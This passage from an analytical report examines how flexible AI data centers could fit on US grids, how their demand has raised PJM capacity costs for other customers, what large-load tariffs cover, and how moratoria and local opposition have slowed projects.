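| 0.25% | 76 GW | 22 | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 44 | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 88 | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 438 | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

At the 0.25% level, the average cut is about a quarter of the new load (22 ÷ 85). The new load keeps at least half of its power in nearly 90% of the affected hours.

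At 0.5% curtailment, PJM has room for 18 GW, MISO for 15 GW, and ERCOT and SPP for 10 GW each. These amounts are large compared with current data center use but small compared with developers' requests. The 10 GW in Texas is about a twentieth of the load eligible for ERCOT's Batch Zero study.

Some of the assumptions are cautious. Grid operators plan for more than their highest past peak, and the study doesn't count that reserve. It also assumes the new load runs at full power all the time, while real data centers average perhaps 70%. But the study leaves out how long power plants take to start and how quickly they can change output. The cuts it reports are also averages over nine years, so a year of extreme weather would require larger ones.

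### Where the estimate shrinks

The study's biggest omission is network limits. It assumes power can reach every site in a region, and Norris and colleagues warn that a flexible data center could still overload nearby lines.

Flexibility can also help with local limits, but the campus has to be able to cut its power use when a line fails. The substation described earlier has three 500 MW lines and a local peak of 700 MW. A 500 MW campus would raise the peak to 1,200 MW, which the three lines can carry together but which would overload the remaining two if one failed. If the campus could reliably drop 200 MW within minutes of a failure, it might connect without a new line. It would rarely have to do so, but it would get almost no warning, and the cut could last until crews repaired the line, which might take days.

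*Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (Fatima and Li, 2026) found much less benefit from flexibility on the data center's side. It modeled a data center on a small distribution network over 24 hours to find the largest computing load the wires could carry. Without any flexibility, the limit was about 10.5 MW. Delaying jobs and drawing on backup batteries raised it by only 2.1–5.4%, or at most about 0.6 MW. When the utility used switches to send power over less crowded wires, capacity rose by 42.5–45%.

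Fatima and Li's results differ from the Duke result partly because their model let the data center delay work but not abandon it, and required it to keep some battery charge for outages. A site that already runs near full power has little spare capacity to catch up on delayed work. The model covers one small network, and the gains varied greatly with the connection point, so the percentages may not apply to a campus on the high-voltage grid. Still, the results suggest that utilities should check what their own switches can do before they rely on customers to cut back.

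The grid has less room in spring and fall than the demand figures imply, because owners take plants and lines out of service for maintenance then. In October, Christopher Pilong of PJM told a FERC conference that the near-constant demand of data centers makes those seasons harder to manage, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026). The Duke study probably overstates the room in April, May, September and October, because it applied the summer limit to those months as if all the summer's power plants were available.

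PJM's expected supply shortfall for 2028/29 would further reduce the room on its grid. If ordinary demand used up the supply first, flexible data centers there would have to cut their power use more often than estimated from historical data.

### How a data center can use less power

Delaying AI training is the simplest way to cut power use at peak hours, because no user is waiting. The software saves a checkpoint, pauses and resumes later. But many data centers mostly run models that respond to users' requests, which can't wait. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, attributes about 30% of an AI model's annual energy use to training and 60% to answering requests.

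A company can also move work to another region if it has idle chips there. Alphabet and Microsoft were short of computing capacity in 2026, so they may have had few to spare. Moving work to a nearby region may not help during a heat wave, which can strain several neighboring grids at once.

Slowing the chips reduces their power use by a larger percentage than their speed. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to its frequency times the square of its voltage, so lowering both by 10% cuts that power by about 27% (1 − 0.9³), while the chip does about 10% less work. The percentage saving for the whole site is smaller because memory and other equipment still need power.

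Operators can cool a building in advance and then run the cooling less during the peak. EPRI puts cooling at 30–40% of a data center's energy use, but new AI sites can save less power this way. At the PUE of 1.2 that Van Nieuwerburgh used, everything except the computers takes only 17% of the site's power.

Batteries and generators let the computers keep running while the site draws less from the grid, but backup batteries typically last only minutes. A 500 MW campus needs about 42 megawatt-hours to run for five minutes and 850 megawatt-hours to replace all of its grid power for 1.7 hours.

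### What trials have shown

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in 2012 that data centers could typically cut their power use by 10% within 6 to 15 minutes. Google has since reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the Southeast, Europe and Taiwan. These cases show that ordinary data centers can cut power use when the grid is strained, but not how much a large AI campus could cut.

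In a May 2025 test in Phoenix, the startup Emerald AI used its software to cut the power use of 256 GPUs in an Oracle data center by 25% for three hours. Jobs were labeled by how much delay their owners would accept, and the software slowed or paused the jobs that could be delayed most while keeping the others within their limits. The cut was about as deep as the average cut in the Duke study and lasted longer. But 256 GPUs draw only a few hundred kilowatts, less than a thousandth of the power of a 500 MW campus, and some hours in the study require cuts of more than half.

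Cryptocurrency miners have made the deepest cuts. One mining company in Texas at times reduced its demand by 95%, and in one month it earned more from helping the grid than from mining Bitcoin. Miners can stop without keeping customers waiting, so their cuts are weak evidence of what AI data centers could do.

*A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (Dhakal, Chamana and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes modeled potential from verified capability. It finds that laboratory tests and demonstrations have shown that backup batteries can support a grid, but not that every site can spare the energy. A planner deciding whether to postpone a substation therefore needs evidence from the campus in question.

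### Non-firm connections

A flexible data center gains little unless the utility will connect it sooner or charge it less. Under a non-firm connection, the utility does so in exchange for the right to cut the customer's power when the grid is short of capacity. Dhakal and colleagues point out that the contract must define the customer's normal use, the notice it gets before a cut, how it returns to full power, and the penalty if it fails to reduce its use.

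Some utilities already offer such terms. Pacific Gas and Electric, in California, has a pilot program, Flex Connect, that gives large customers earlier service if they use less power when the local grid is full. In 2022, ERCOT began letting large loads that it can control directly apply to be studied as flexible customers, which could let them connect more megawatts. By 2023, more than 750 MW of cryptocurrency mines and similar loads had registered for direct control.

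FERC ordered non-firm services for data centers beside power plants in PJM. A customer that takes power only when the grid has room pays for transmission as needed, and PJM has no duty to serve it at other times, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. The customer must still pay for services that keep the whole grid working, such as the ability to restart it after a blackout. The law firm Willkie (2026) describes an "anti-toggling" rule, which stops customers from switching between firm and non-firm service to take advantage of the capacity market. Without it, a data center could give up firm service when capacity was expensive and reclaim it when prices fell.

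FERC set some of the rates and terms for these services in June, according to the Troutman Energy Report (2026), but the services may not be available until June 2029. A data center without a neighboring power plant has to wait for the wider reforms that grid operators filed in November, several of which deal with flexible loads.

### PJM's plan to cut data centers first

PJM tried to go further and require flexibility from new data centers that brought no supply of their own. Its independent market monitor had suggested a stricter approach, making large loads wait in a queue until there were enough plants and lines to serve them. In November 2025, while PJM was still considering its options, the monitor filed a complaint with FERC to establish that PJM could refuse large loads. PJM's board instead chose to let them connect if they brought capacity or accepted curtailment, according to RTO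 Insider, and FERC denied the complaint.

PJM's board proposed the curtailment plan in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* put its threshold at 50 MW. Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, reported that large users in all 13 PJM states could lose power during shortages. Howland (2026), in *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*, reported that the research firm ClearView Energy Partners expected FERC's response to affect how quickly developers could build and who would bear the risk of a shortage.

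The plan would have let a developer start years earlier and made its demand less likely to cause outages for other customers. But on October 9 FERC rejected most of it, including the interim service and the rules on bringing new capacity, and kept only two small pieces, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026).

The decision left the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). But the states share a grid. If Virginia made its data centers cut power use first and Ohio did not, Virginia's would give up power in a shortage that Ohio's had helped to cause.

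### Texas's shut-off law

Texas can set such a rule itself, since FERC has almost no authority over ERCOT's market. Under Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, loads of 75 MW or more that connect after December 31, 2025, must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off when ERCOT orders emergency outages. In an emergency, ERCOT can also have large customers run backup generators or reduce demand. The law also calls for a voluntary program that would pay large loads to cut back with at least a day's notice.

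The law is in force but has had little practical test, partly because Governor Abbott's pause has held up new connections since August. The mandatory shut-off frees less room than a non-firm connection would, because it sets the order in which customers lose power in an emergency. To connect more load with the same plants and lines, ERCOT would also have to count on cuts before an emergency began.

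### Is the lost computing worth it?

AI chips are expensive, and their owners want them to run all the time. Microsoft pays Nebius $11.6 million per megawatt each year under a contract for computing, which gives a rough price for lost computing. At that rate, giving up 0.25% of a year's computing would cost about $29,000 per megawatt, or $14.5 million for a 500 MW campus. Starting a year earlier would bring in $5.8 billion, 400 times as much. Even a 5% cut would cost the campus only $290 million a year.

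The same figures help explain why data centers have rarely joined programs that pay customers to cut demand. PJM's capacity price for the year starting in June 2024 was about $10,600 per megawatt, well below the $29,000 cost of the cuts. The price for 2028/29 is about $119,000, so the cuts could now pay for themselves even if they don't get a data center connected to the grid sooner. This assumes PJM would credit the full cut, and it excludes the cost of work lost in an abrupt stop.

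Service contracts are a harder problem. Many promise nearly constant availability and penalize failure, as Norris and colleagues note. A company that runs its own AI training can pause it, but a landlord with many tenants may not control the computers and has to negotiate with each tenant. Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, argues that customers who arrive "ready to flex" will get power faster, which gives landlords a reason to include cuts in power use in new leases.

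Running diesel generators lets a data center keep computing during a cut, but it pollutes the air. The federal "Tier 2" standard limits large diesel engines to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 500 MW campus that covered a 0.25% cut entirely with diesel would emit up to 70 tonnes of these pollutants a year. In regions with summer peaks, much of this would come on hot afternoons, when smog forms most easily. Cleaner generators and batteries reduce the pollution, and air permits may limit how long older engines can run.

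Batteries can cover most of the short cuts in the Duke study, but not a long emergency. In February 2021, ERCOT ordered outages for nearly three days during a winter storm. A 500 MW campus would have needed about 35,000 megawatt-hours of storage to run without the grid for that long, more than 17 times the capacity of a four-hour battery with the same power output. Without enough diesel, it would have had to shut down. The shutdown would have cost about $46 million in revenue at the Nebius rate and freed enough power for roughly 100,000 Texas homes.

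## Who pays for the new plants and lines?

Households in PJM's region are already paying more for electricity because of data centers. PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four capacity auctions to them. Across the country, though, prices have tended to rise less in states where electricity use grew fastest, because those states spread the cost of the existing grid over more sales. Many utilities now have special tariffs that commit data centers to paying for the lines they need, but these tariffs protect other customers less from the cost of new power plants.

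### The parts of a bill

An electricity bill has four main parts. The energy charge covers the fuel and other costs of producing each kilowatt-hour. The capacity charge pays power plants to be available at peak demand. Transmission charges pay for high-voltage lines, and distribution charges pay for local poles, wires and transformers.

Extra demand raises the energy price when the grid has to run more expensive plants, because the most expensive plant needed in each hour sets the price for every plant. It raises the capacity price in a similar way when supply is tight. A data center that brings its own low-cost plant can lower both prices. A new line adds to transmission costs, but the data center also helps pay for existing lines. Distribution costs change least, because a large campus usually connects directly to the high-voltage network.

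The figures in this table come from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor. They are wholesale costs, so they leave out local distribution.

| PJM cost, $ per megawatt-hour | Jan–June 2025 | Jan–June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 49.21 | 72.68 | 23.47 |
| Capacity | 6.39 | 19.61 | 13.22 |
| Transmission | 18.82 | 19.88 | 1.06 |
| Total, with minor items | 76.16 | 114.50 | 38.34 |

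Energy accounts for about 60% of the increase. January 2026 made up a third of the six months' total cost. Energy averaged $155 per megawatt-hour that month, compared with $40–48 from March to June. Data centers draw power fairly steadily all year, so they can't explain a one-month spike by themselves, but they do leave the grid with less spare capacity during cold spells.

The capacity increase is more closely linked to data centers. Monitoring Analytics estimates that their effect on capacity prices added $11.11 per megawatt-hour to the cost of wholesale power in the first half of 2026, about 10% of the total. Without it, the cost would have been $103.40. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) gives a similar share for the year through late August. Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, says data centers have also raised energy and transmission costs, which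 the $11.11 does not include.

### How the monitor reached $29.4 billion

Monitoring Analytics attributes 38% of the July 2026 auction's charges to data centers, or $6.3 billion out of $16.4 billion. Bowring told Utility Dive that the charges came to $63.6 billion over four auctions.

The monitor compares each auction with a hypothetical one in which PJM's demand forecast contains no data centers, existing or planned. The forecast for 2028/29 included 21,470 MW of data center demand, about 13% of the peak. Without it, PJM would have needed roughly 20,200 MW less capacity. It would have had a surplus of about 13,000 MW instead of a 6,831 MW shortfall, and everyone would have paid a lower price.

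This is why data centers can make up 13% of the demand but account for 38% of the cost. If they paid in proportion to their share of peak demand, they would pay about $2.1 billion of the $16.4 billion. Other customers would pay the remaining $14.3 billion, about 40% more than the $10.1 billion they would pay in a market without data centers.

The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the previous auction's cost to data centers, including $6.2 billion to ones not yet built, according to Utility Dive. Customers will pay the higher price even if some of those projects never open.

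Consumer advocates have therefore focused on the forecast. In October 2025, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel asked PJM's board to step in, warning that a data center "land rush" would cost customers billions of dollars (*Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast*, 2025). In November 2026, the monitor and several states' advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026).

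### Objections to the estimate

The comparison changes demand but holds supply fixed. If data centers had never been built, lower prices would have led some owners to close plants, and the price would then have recovered somewhat. The $29.4 billion therefore measures the short-term effect better than the long-term one.

The price cap, by contrast, lowers the cost that the monitor attributes to data centers. Without the cap, the July auction would have cost $13.3 billion more, and the monitor's method would have attributed that increase to data centers too, because the price without them would have been below the cap.

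The shortage had several causes. Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, attributed about half of the ninefold price jump for the year starting in June 2025 to growth in demand, mostly from data centers, and the rest to other changes such as plant closures and new auction rules. They work for the consulting firm E3, and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the study and reviewed it before publication.

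Their result is consistent with the monitor's. When supply is tight, removing any large cause of the shortage lowers the price a lot. An analyst could use the monitor's method to attribute billions of dollars to the 15 GW of plants that have retired in PJM since 2022, and the causes' shares could add up to more than 100%. So the monitor's estimate supports the claim that prices would be much lower without data centers, but not that data centers are the only reason prices are high.

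Others blame PJM itself. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) rebuilds the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy and estimates that errors in PJM's version cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. The authors' firm, SemiAnalysis, sells access to the rebuilt model. Even if the estimate is right, data centers could still have raised the price, because a buyer that overstates its needs pays even more when demand grows.

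In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, staff at New Jersey's utility regulator reached a conclusion between these positions (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026). They called data centers the primary driver of the current risk of shortages, but also blamed the obstacles to building new plants.

### From an auction price to a monthly bill

A capacity price in dollars per megawatt-day says little to a household, but the conversion is short. Suppose a home uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month and draws 2.5 kilowatts when demand on PJM's grid peaks. PJM requires 0.94 MW of accredited capacity for each megawatt of peak demand, so the home needs 2.35 kilowatts, or 0.00235 MW. Assume also that its supplier buys all its capacity at the auction price and passes on the cost without a markup. At $325 per megawatt-day, the home pays:

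0.00235 MW × $325 × 30.4 days = about $23 a month

The same calculation gives about $2 at $28.92, the price for the year starting in June 2024. It gives about $40 at $555, the price in most of the region in PJM's simulation without a cap. If data centers raise other customers' capacity costs by 40%, they account for nearly $7 of the $23.

PJM expected the July 2025 auction to add 1.5–5% to some customers' bills, according to Energy Central's *PJM’s Latest Capacity Auction*. That auction raised the price from $269.92 to $329.17, which would cost this home another $4.20 a month. That is 2.6% of a $160 bill, within PJM's forecast range.

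How much the capacity auction price affects customers' bills depends on who owns the power plants. Dominion's customers in Virginia pay for plants that the utility owns, so the price affects them less. New Jersey's utilities buy their customers' power through PJM's markets, and Lahvis and colleagues describe those customers as fully exposed to the results. Average bills in New Jersey rose by 17–20% in 2025, partly because of capacity prices.

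### When new demand lowers rates

Much of a utility's cost is fixed, so selling more electricity can reduce the cost per megawatt-hour. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 20 TWh, or $50 per megawatt-hour. A 500 MW campus that averages 70% of its maximum power adds about 3.1 TWh of sales a year. If serving it adds $50 million a year to fixed costs, the average falls to about $45.50. If it adds $300 million, the average rises to about $56. The average stays at $50 if the added cost is about $153 million a year.

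The IEA similarly says that new demand can lower prices where the grid has spare supply, and that steady demand helps more because it makes fuller use of plants and lines. Where supply is tight, new demand requires investment that can raise prices. Data centers increase this risk because they are large, cluster together, and arrive faster than utilities can build. PJM meets only one of the IEA's favorable conditions, steady demand.

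Customers benefit from the extra sales only if regulators count those sales when setting rates. In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Burgess (2026) argues that some utilities combine updated costs with older, lower sales figures when they ask for new rates. In the $50 million case, the utility would divide $1.05 billion by the old 20 TWh and charge $52.50 per MWh. It would then collect about $160 million a year more than its fixed costs until regulators reset the rate.

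*Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group, found that prices had tended to fall in states where demand grew and rise in states where it shrank. Large data center loads did not appear to change that pattern. Beer and colleagues cite a study by the consulting firm Bates White in which Texas and Virginia had the largest increases in demand and the smallest rate increases, while demand fell in California and New York, which had the largest rate increases.

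These comparisons can't show that data centers lowered prices. California's utilities have spent heavily on preventing wildfires, for example, and data center developers look for states with cheap power. A Georgia Tech working paper that looked at counties instead of states found that rates rose slightly, on average, after a county's first data center arrived. The older data also comes mostly from years when grids had spare capacity. The Berkeley and Brattle researchers point to PJM as a sign that the pattern may not last.

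Beer and colleagues reviewed 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers in the past. One of those studies was E3's own work for Virginia's legislature. Another E3 study, of Amazon data centers in four utility areas, found that each site paid an average of $3.4 million more than it cost to serve.

This is compatible with the monitor's estimate because the two measure different things. E3 defines a subsidy as a customer paying less than the cost it causes while others make up the difference. A data center that pays $325 for its capacity, like everyone else, receives no obvious subsidy, but its demand is one reason the price is that high.

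### Fuel, storms and old equipment

Inflation accounts for most of the increase in American electricity prices since 2019. The average price rose by almost 29%, according to the research firm Rhodium Group, but by 3% after adjusting for inflation, according to Berkeley figures in Utility Dive. Before adjusting for inflation, household rates rose by 33%, compared with 26% for commercial customers and 27% for industrial ones.

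Spending on the grid itself was the main reason costs rose in the regions where prices increased most. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group attribute this spending to aging equipment, protection against storms and wildfires, repairs after storms, and expansion. Only expansion has much to do with data centers. However, higher equipment prices made all four more expensive, and data centers have contributed to those prices by competing for transformers and breakers.

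Natural gas explains more of the change from year to year, because gas plants often set the price of energy. Rhodium Group says cheap gas is no longer assured, citing armed conflicts and exports of liquefied gas. Data centers also add to gas demand. Rissman and Gimon (2026), in *Behind-the-meter data center gas plants will raise US energy bills*, argue that even a data center that isn't connected to the grid can raise other people's bills if it burns gas. That would weaken one of the main arguments for on-site power, that it spares other customers the cost.

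In 2025 the national average electricity price rose 2.6% faster than inflation. E&E News' *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* treats this as a possible warning sign, because prices had generally kept pace with inflation in earlier years. One year of data isn't enough to separate the effect of data centers from that of gas prices, which also rose in 2025. The effect of data centers is clearest in PJM's capacity prices, and the national average mostly hides it.

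### What large-load tariffs cover

A large-load tariff sets special rates and contract terms for very large customers. Beer and colleagues count at least 38 new tariffs since 2018, 30 of them in 2025 and 2026. Martucci reports that upfront payments, exit fees and fixed schedules for increasing demand have become more common in these tariffs (*Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*, 2026).

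The central term is usually a minimum bill, which requires the customer to pay for most of the power it contracts for even if it uses less. A long contract continues those payments for a decade or more, and an exit fee covers some of the remaining payments if the customer leaves early. If the customer can't pay, the utility can collect from collateral, such as cash or a bank guarantee.

AEP Ohio, which serves the Columbus area, has had a data center tariff since July 2025. Virginia's State Corporation Commission approved one for Dominion in November 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

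| Term | AEP Ohio | Dominion in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | New data centers above 25 MW | Customers of 25 MW or more with steady demand |
| Contract | Up to 12 years, including a 4-year ramp | 14 years |
| Minimum payment for wires | 85% of contracted demand | 85% of contracted demand |
| Minimum payment for generation | None | 60% of contracted demand |

AEP Ohio's tariff sets no minimum charge for generation because the company owns only wires. Its customers buy their electricity from competing suppliers or through a separate auction. The tariff can therefore protect other customers if a new substation goes unused, but it does nothing about the capacity price.

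Dominion's tariff covers part of the cost of generation. Suppose a campus contracts for 500 MW but needs only 200 MW. It pays for 425 MW of wires and 300 MW of generation. If Dominion has built or bought enough generation for the full 500 MW, it has to find another buyer for the 200 MW the campus isn't paying for or recover the cost from other customers. Dominion could probably sell that power in today's market, but selling it would be harder if AI spending collapsed, because many data centers might cut back at once.

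Even a 100% minimum for generation would not stop a data center from raising the regional price of capacity. Dominion's tariff divides Dominion's costs among its own customers, so it can't compensate a household in New Jersey that pays more because of a data center in Virginia.

### Promises to pay

On March 4, 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers' energy and infrastructure needs. Bowring told Utility Dive that PJM's current rules make the pledge impossible to keep. Even a company that pays every charge on its own bill has no way to refund the higher price its demand imposes on everyone else.

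Bowring proposes taking data centers out of the main auction. Data centers would first try to contract for their own generation, and PJM would hold a separate auction with 15-year contracts for those that couldn't. The price for other customers would no longer depend on forecasts of data center growth. Existing plants would mostly serve existing customers, and data centers would pay the high cost of new plants.

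The plan would come closest to fulfilling the pledge, but it would treat a new data center differently from a new factory that uses the same amount of power. FERC has already objected to possible discrimination in PJM's plan to curtail large loads, so it might object to a separate auction too.

In January, Microsoft went further than the joint pledge by saying it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centers. In Wisconsin, where it is building a large campus, Microsoft supported the idea of a special rate for very large customers but disputed some of the terms that the local utility, We Energies, proposed. Such disputes can arise because a promise to cover the full cost doesn't settle how long a company must keep paying, how much collateral it must post, or which plants and lines the utility would have built anyway.

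### If a data center closes early

Who bears the loss depends on when the project ends. This table applies to a utility that owns its power plants and has a typical large-load tariff.

| When the project ends | What the utility has paid for | Who bears most of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| During design | Studies and engineering | The developer |
| During construction | Part of a substation, line or plant | The developer, up to its collateral and exit fee |
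| During the contract | Finished lines and plants | The developer, if it can pay |
| After the contract | Lines and plants with decades left to run | Other customers, unless new demand replaces it |

The last row can involve a lot of money because power plants outlast the contracts. A 500 MW campus needs about 595 MW of gas plants under PJM's rules. At an assumed $2,500 per kilowatt, those plants would cost about $1.5 billion. If the utility recovers that cost evenly over 30 years and the campus closes when its 14-year contract ends, about $800 million remains unrecovered. Regulators can make shareholders pay some of it, but they rarely do for a plant they approved as necessary.

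An exit fee can also go unpaid, because developers often create a separate company for each campus, and that company may own little besides a half-finished building. The utility can then recover only the collateral, unless a richer parent company has guaranteed the rest.

Where independent companies own the power plants, as in much of PJM, their investors bear the loss on an unneeded plant, but customers still pay the capacity price resulting from the demand forecast. PJM's market monitor called the effect of data centers on the auctions through 2027/28 "irreversible", according to Utility Dive, because customers will keep paying those prices until May 2028.

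PJM's backstop purchase would shift more of the risk from investors to customers. Someone has to keep paying for its 15-year contracts even if the demand disappears. Lahvis and colleagues warn that such long commitments need careful limits to protect existing customers. At the plan's maximum average price of $555 per megawatt-day, capacity for a 500 MW campus would cost about $95 million a year. If the campus closed after five years, the remaining payments would total about $950 million, less whatever the capacity was then worth to other customers.

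## Why are states and towns stopping data center projects?

People oppose data centers because of the noise, the water use, the loss of land and the small number of permanent jobs, as well as electricity prices, and their towns and counties can often reject a project. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and in July New York became the first state to pause permits for large data centers. But many of the affected projects are only delayed, and construction is at a record high, so refusals have probably postponed or moved more demand than they have prevented.

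### Who can stop a project

| Power | Who holds it | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Town or county | No data center on that site |
| Environmental permits | Usually a state agency | No generators, wetland filling or water use that needs the permit |
| Grid connection and power lines | Utility, state commission | Less grid power or a later start |
| Tax incentives | State, county or town | Higher costs, but no ban |
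| Moratorium | State, county or town | No new approvals for a time |

Zoning rules set what an owner may build on a piece of land. A data center campus planned for farmland usually needs the county or town to change those rules, and elected officials can vote no. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, says in OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026) that local governments evaluate a data center the way they would a Walmart. They therefore look mostly at the site and its neighbors and leave the regional power supply to others. Fortune (2026) reported in January that some places have no zoning at all.

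A town's vote against a data center doesn't always stop it. Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion project, but construction began within weeks, Fortune reported in May 2026. Lawsuits can help opponents. In July, after protests and legal challenges, the developer QTS abandoned a 2,100-acre project near Manassas National Battlefield Park in Virginia that had been years in the making, S&P Global reported.

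Many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. Ending an exemption would not ban data centers, but it would make them more expensive. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, the computers for a 500 MW campus cost about $14 billion, so an exemption from a 6% sales tax would save the owner $840 million, and more each time it replaced the servers. In WXXI News' *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026), Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, a group that studies subsidies, says lawmakers in many states are considering bills to pause or end such tax breaks.

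### New York's moratorium

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026. According to ISOC LIVE's summary, *New York State E.O. 62*, the order tells the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to set aside applications to build or expand data centers that can draw 50 MW or more. It covers only permits the department has discretion to refuse, and only applications the department had not declared complete before July 14. Sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.

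New York's moratorium doesn't affect local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary state permit may be able to go ahead, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). Few campuses large enough to be covered are likely to qualify, because they usually have enough diesel generators to need a state air permit. The 50 MW threshold applies to the combined total for all buildings on one site or on adjoining sites, so a developer can't avoid the moratorium by dividing a campus into 40 MW buildings, though putting the buildings in different towns might work.

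Hochul's office said the pause would last up to a year, but Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) points out that the order contains no such limit. The pause ends when the Department of Public Service submits a final study of data centers' environmental effects, and that study has no deadline. The department must, however, hold a technical conference on large loads by December 31 and, by February 12, 2027, publish a proposal for connecting them.

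Several of the stated reasons concern electricity. In May, data centers had nearly 12 GW of requests in the New York grid operator's queue, more than a third of the state's record peak demand. Over 8 GW of those requests arrived in 2025. The order warns that utilities may build for loads that never fully appear and leave other customers with the cost. It asks the department to consider a fund that would collect money from data centers in advance, possibly including an insurance pool, which could help if a bankrupt developer can't pay its exit fee. The other reasons include water supplies, noise, air quality and lighting.

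The moratorium was still in force in early December, and the legislature wants a stricter one. Both chambers passed a bill in June, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*.

| | Hochul's order | Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest site covered | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| Length | Until the state finishes its study | One year |
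| Exceptions include | Research, education, medicine, manufacturing | Projects already under construction |
| Status | In force | Not yet signed |

The bill would also make each large data center pay for a public hearing on its local effects, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. As of December 2, the bill had not yet reached Hochul. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that environmental advocates and many upstate residents want her to sign it.

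### A county's pause and Maine's veto

Local moratoria are easier to pass than statewide ones. In July, a Maryland county adopted a two-year moratorium, Inside Climate News reported. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on sites of 20 MW or more, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*).

County officials answer mainly to people who would live near the data center. A governor also answers to towns that want the tax revenue and to construction workers across the state. Opponents of New York's bill cite Maine as a precedent. Assemblyman Gray argues in the New York State Assembly's *Assemblyman Gray Calls on the Governor to Veto A11560* that Maine Governor Janet Mills "chose jobs, local control and responsible standards over a blanket freeze". By July, lawmakers in 14 states besides New York had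 considered bills to ban or delay new data centers, according to S&P Global. Six of the bills had failed and a governor had vetoed one.

### How many projects has opposition stopped?

The answer depends on which projects are counted as stopped. A blocked project is one that can't proceed because of opposition, perhaps because officials refused to rezone the land. A delayed project is behind schedule but still active. A cancelled project is one that its developer has dropped but may try again elsewhere.

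The largest count comes from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI research firm 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, from January to March. Another count for the same quarter is 20 canceled projects, worth $42 billion and totaling 3.5 GW. It probably comes from Heatmap Pro, the research arm of the climate news site Heatmap, since Fortune's May article lists more than 20 cancellations that quarter alongside Heatmap's figures of 25 for 2025 and six for 2024.

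| Period | Tracker | Counted | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| 2025 | Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | 25 | 4.7 GW |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | Probably Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | 20 | $42 billion, 3.5 GW |
| Apr–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |

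The 4.7 GW figure comes from Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*, and the April to June figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). By these figures, Data Center Watch's count fell sharply after its record quarter. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that cancellations later doubled, with $64 billion of investment halted from July to September. If the $64 billion covers only cancellations, it isn't comparable with the $68 billion for the previous quarter.

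The cancelled projects were valued at $12 billion per gigawatt, far less than the $41 billion Van Nieuwerburgh estimates for a complete AI data center but close to the $13 billion for everything except the computers. Developers' announced values therefore probably leave out most of the computers, so the $130 billion is not directly comparable to the $725 billion in capital spending. At $12 billion per gigawatt, the 75 projects would total about 11 GW.

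Most planned projects face no organized opposition. In January, opponents were contesting 99 of 770 planned data centers, and about 40% of projects that face sustained opposition get cancelled, according to Heatmap figures in Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'*. If all 99 faced sustained opposition, developers would cancel about 40 of them, or 5% of the total.

Formal bans have stopped even less. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the three projects at 2.3 GW, compared with 38 GW due to open in 2027. Data Center Watch's much larger count is compatible with this, because a town can refuse one project without banning all of them. Data Center Watch (2026) points out in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that many governments also adopt a pause before any developer has applied. It cites Cleveland, where the city council paused new standalone data centers.

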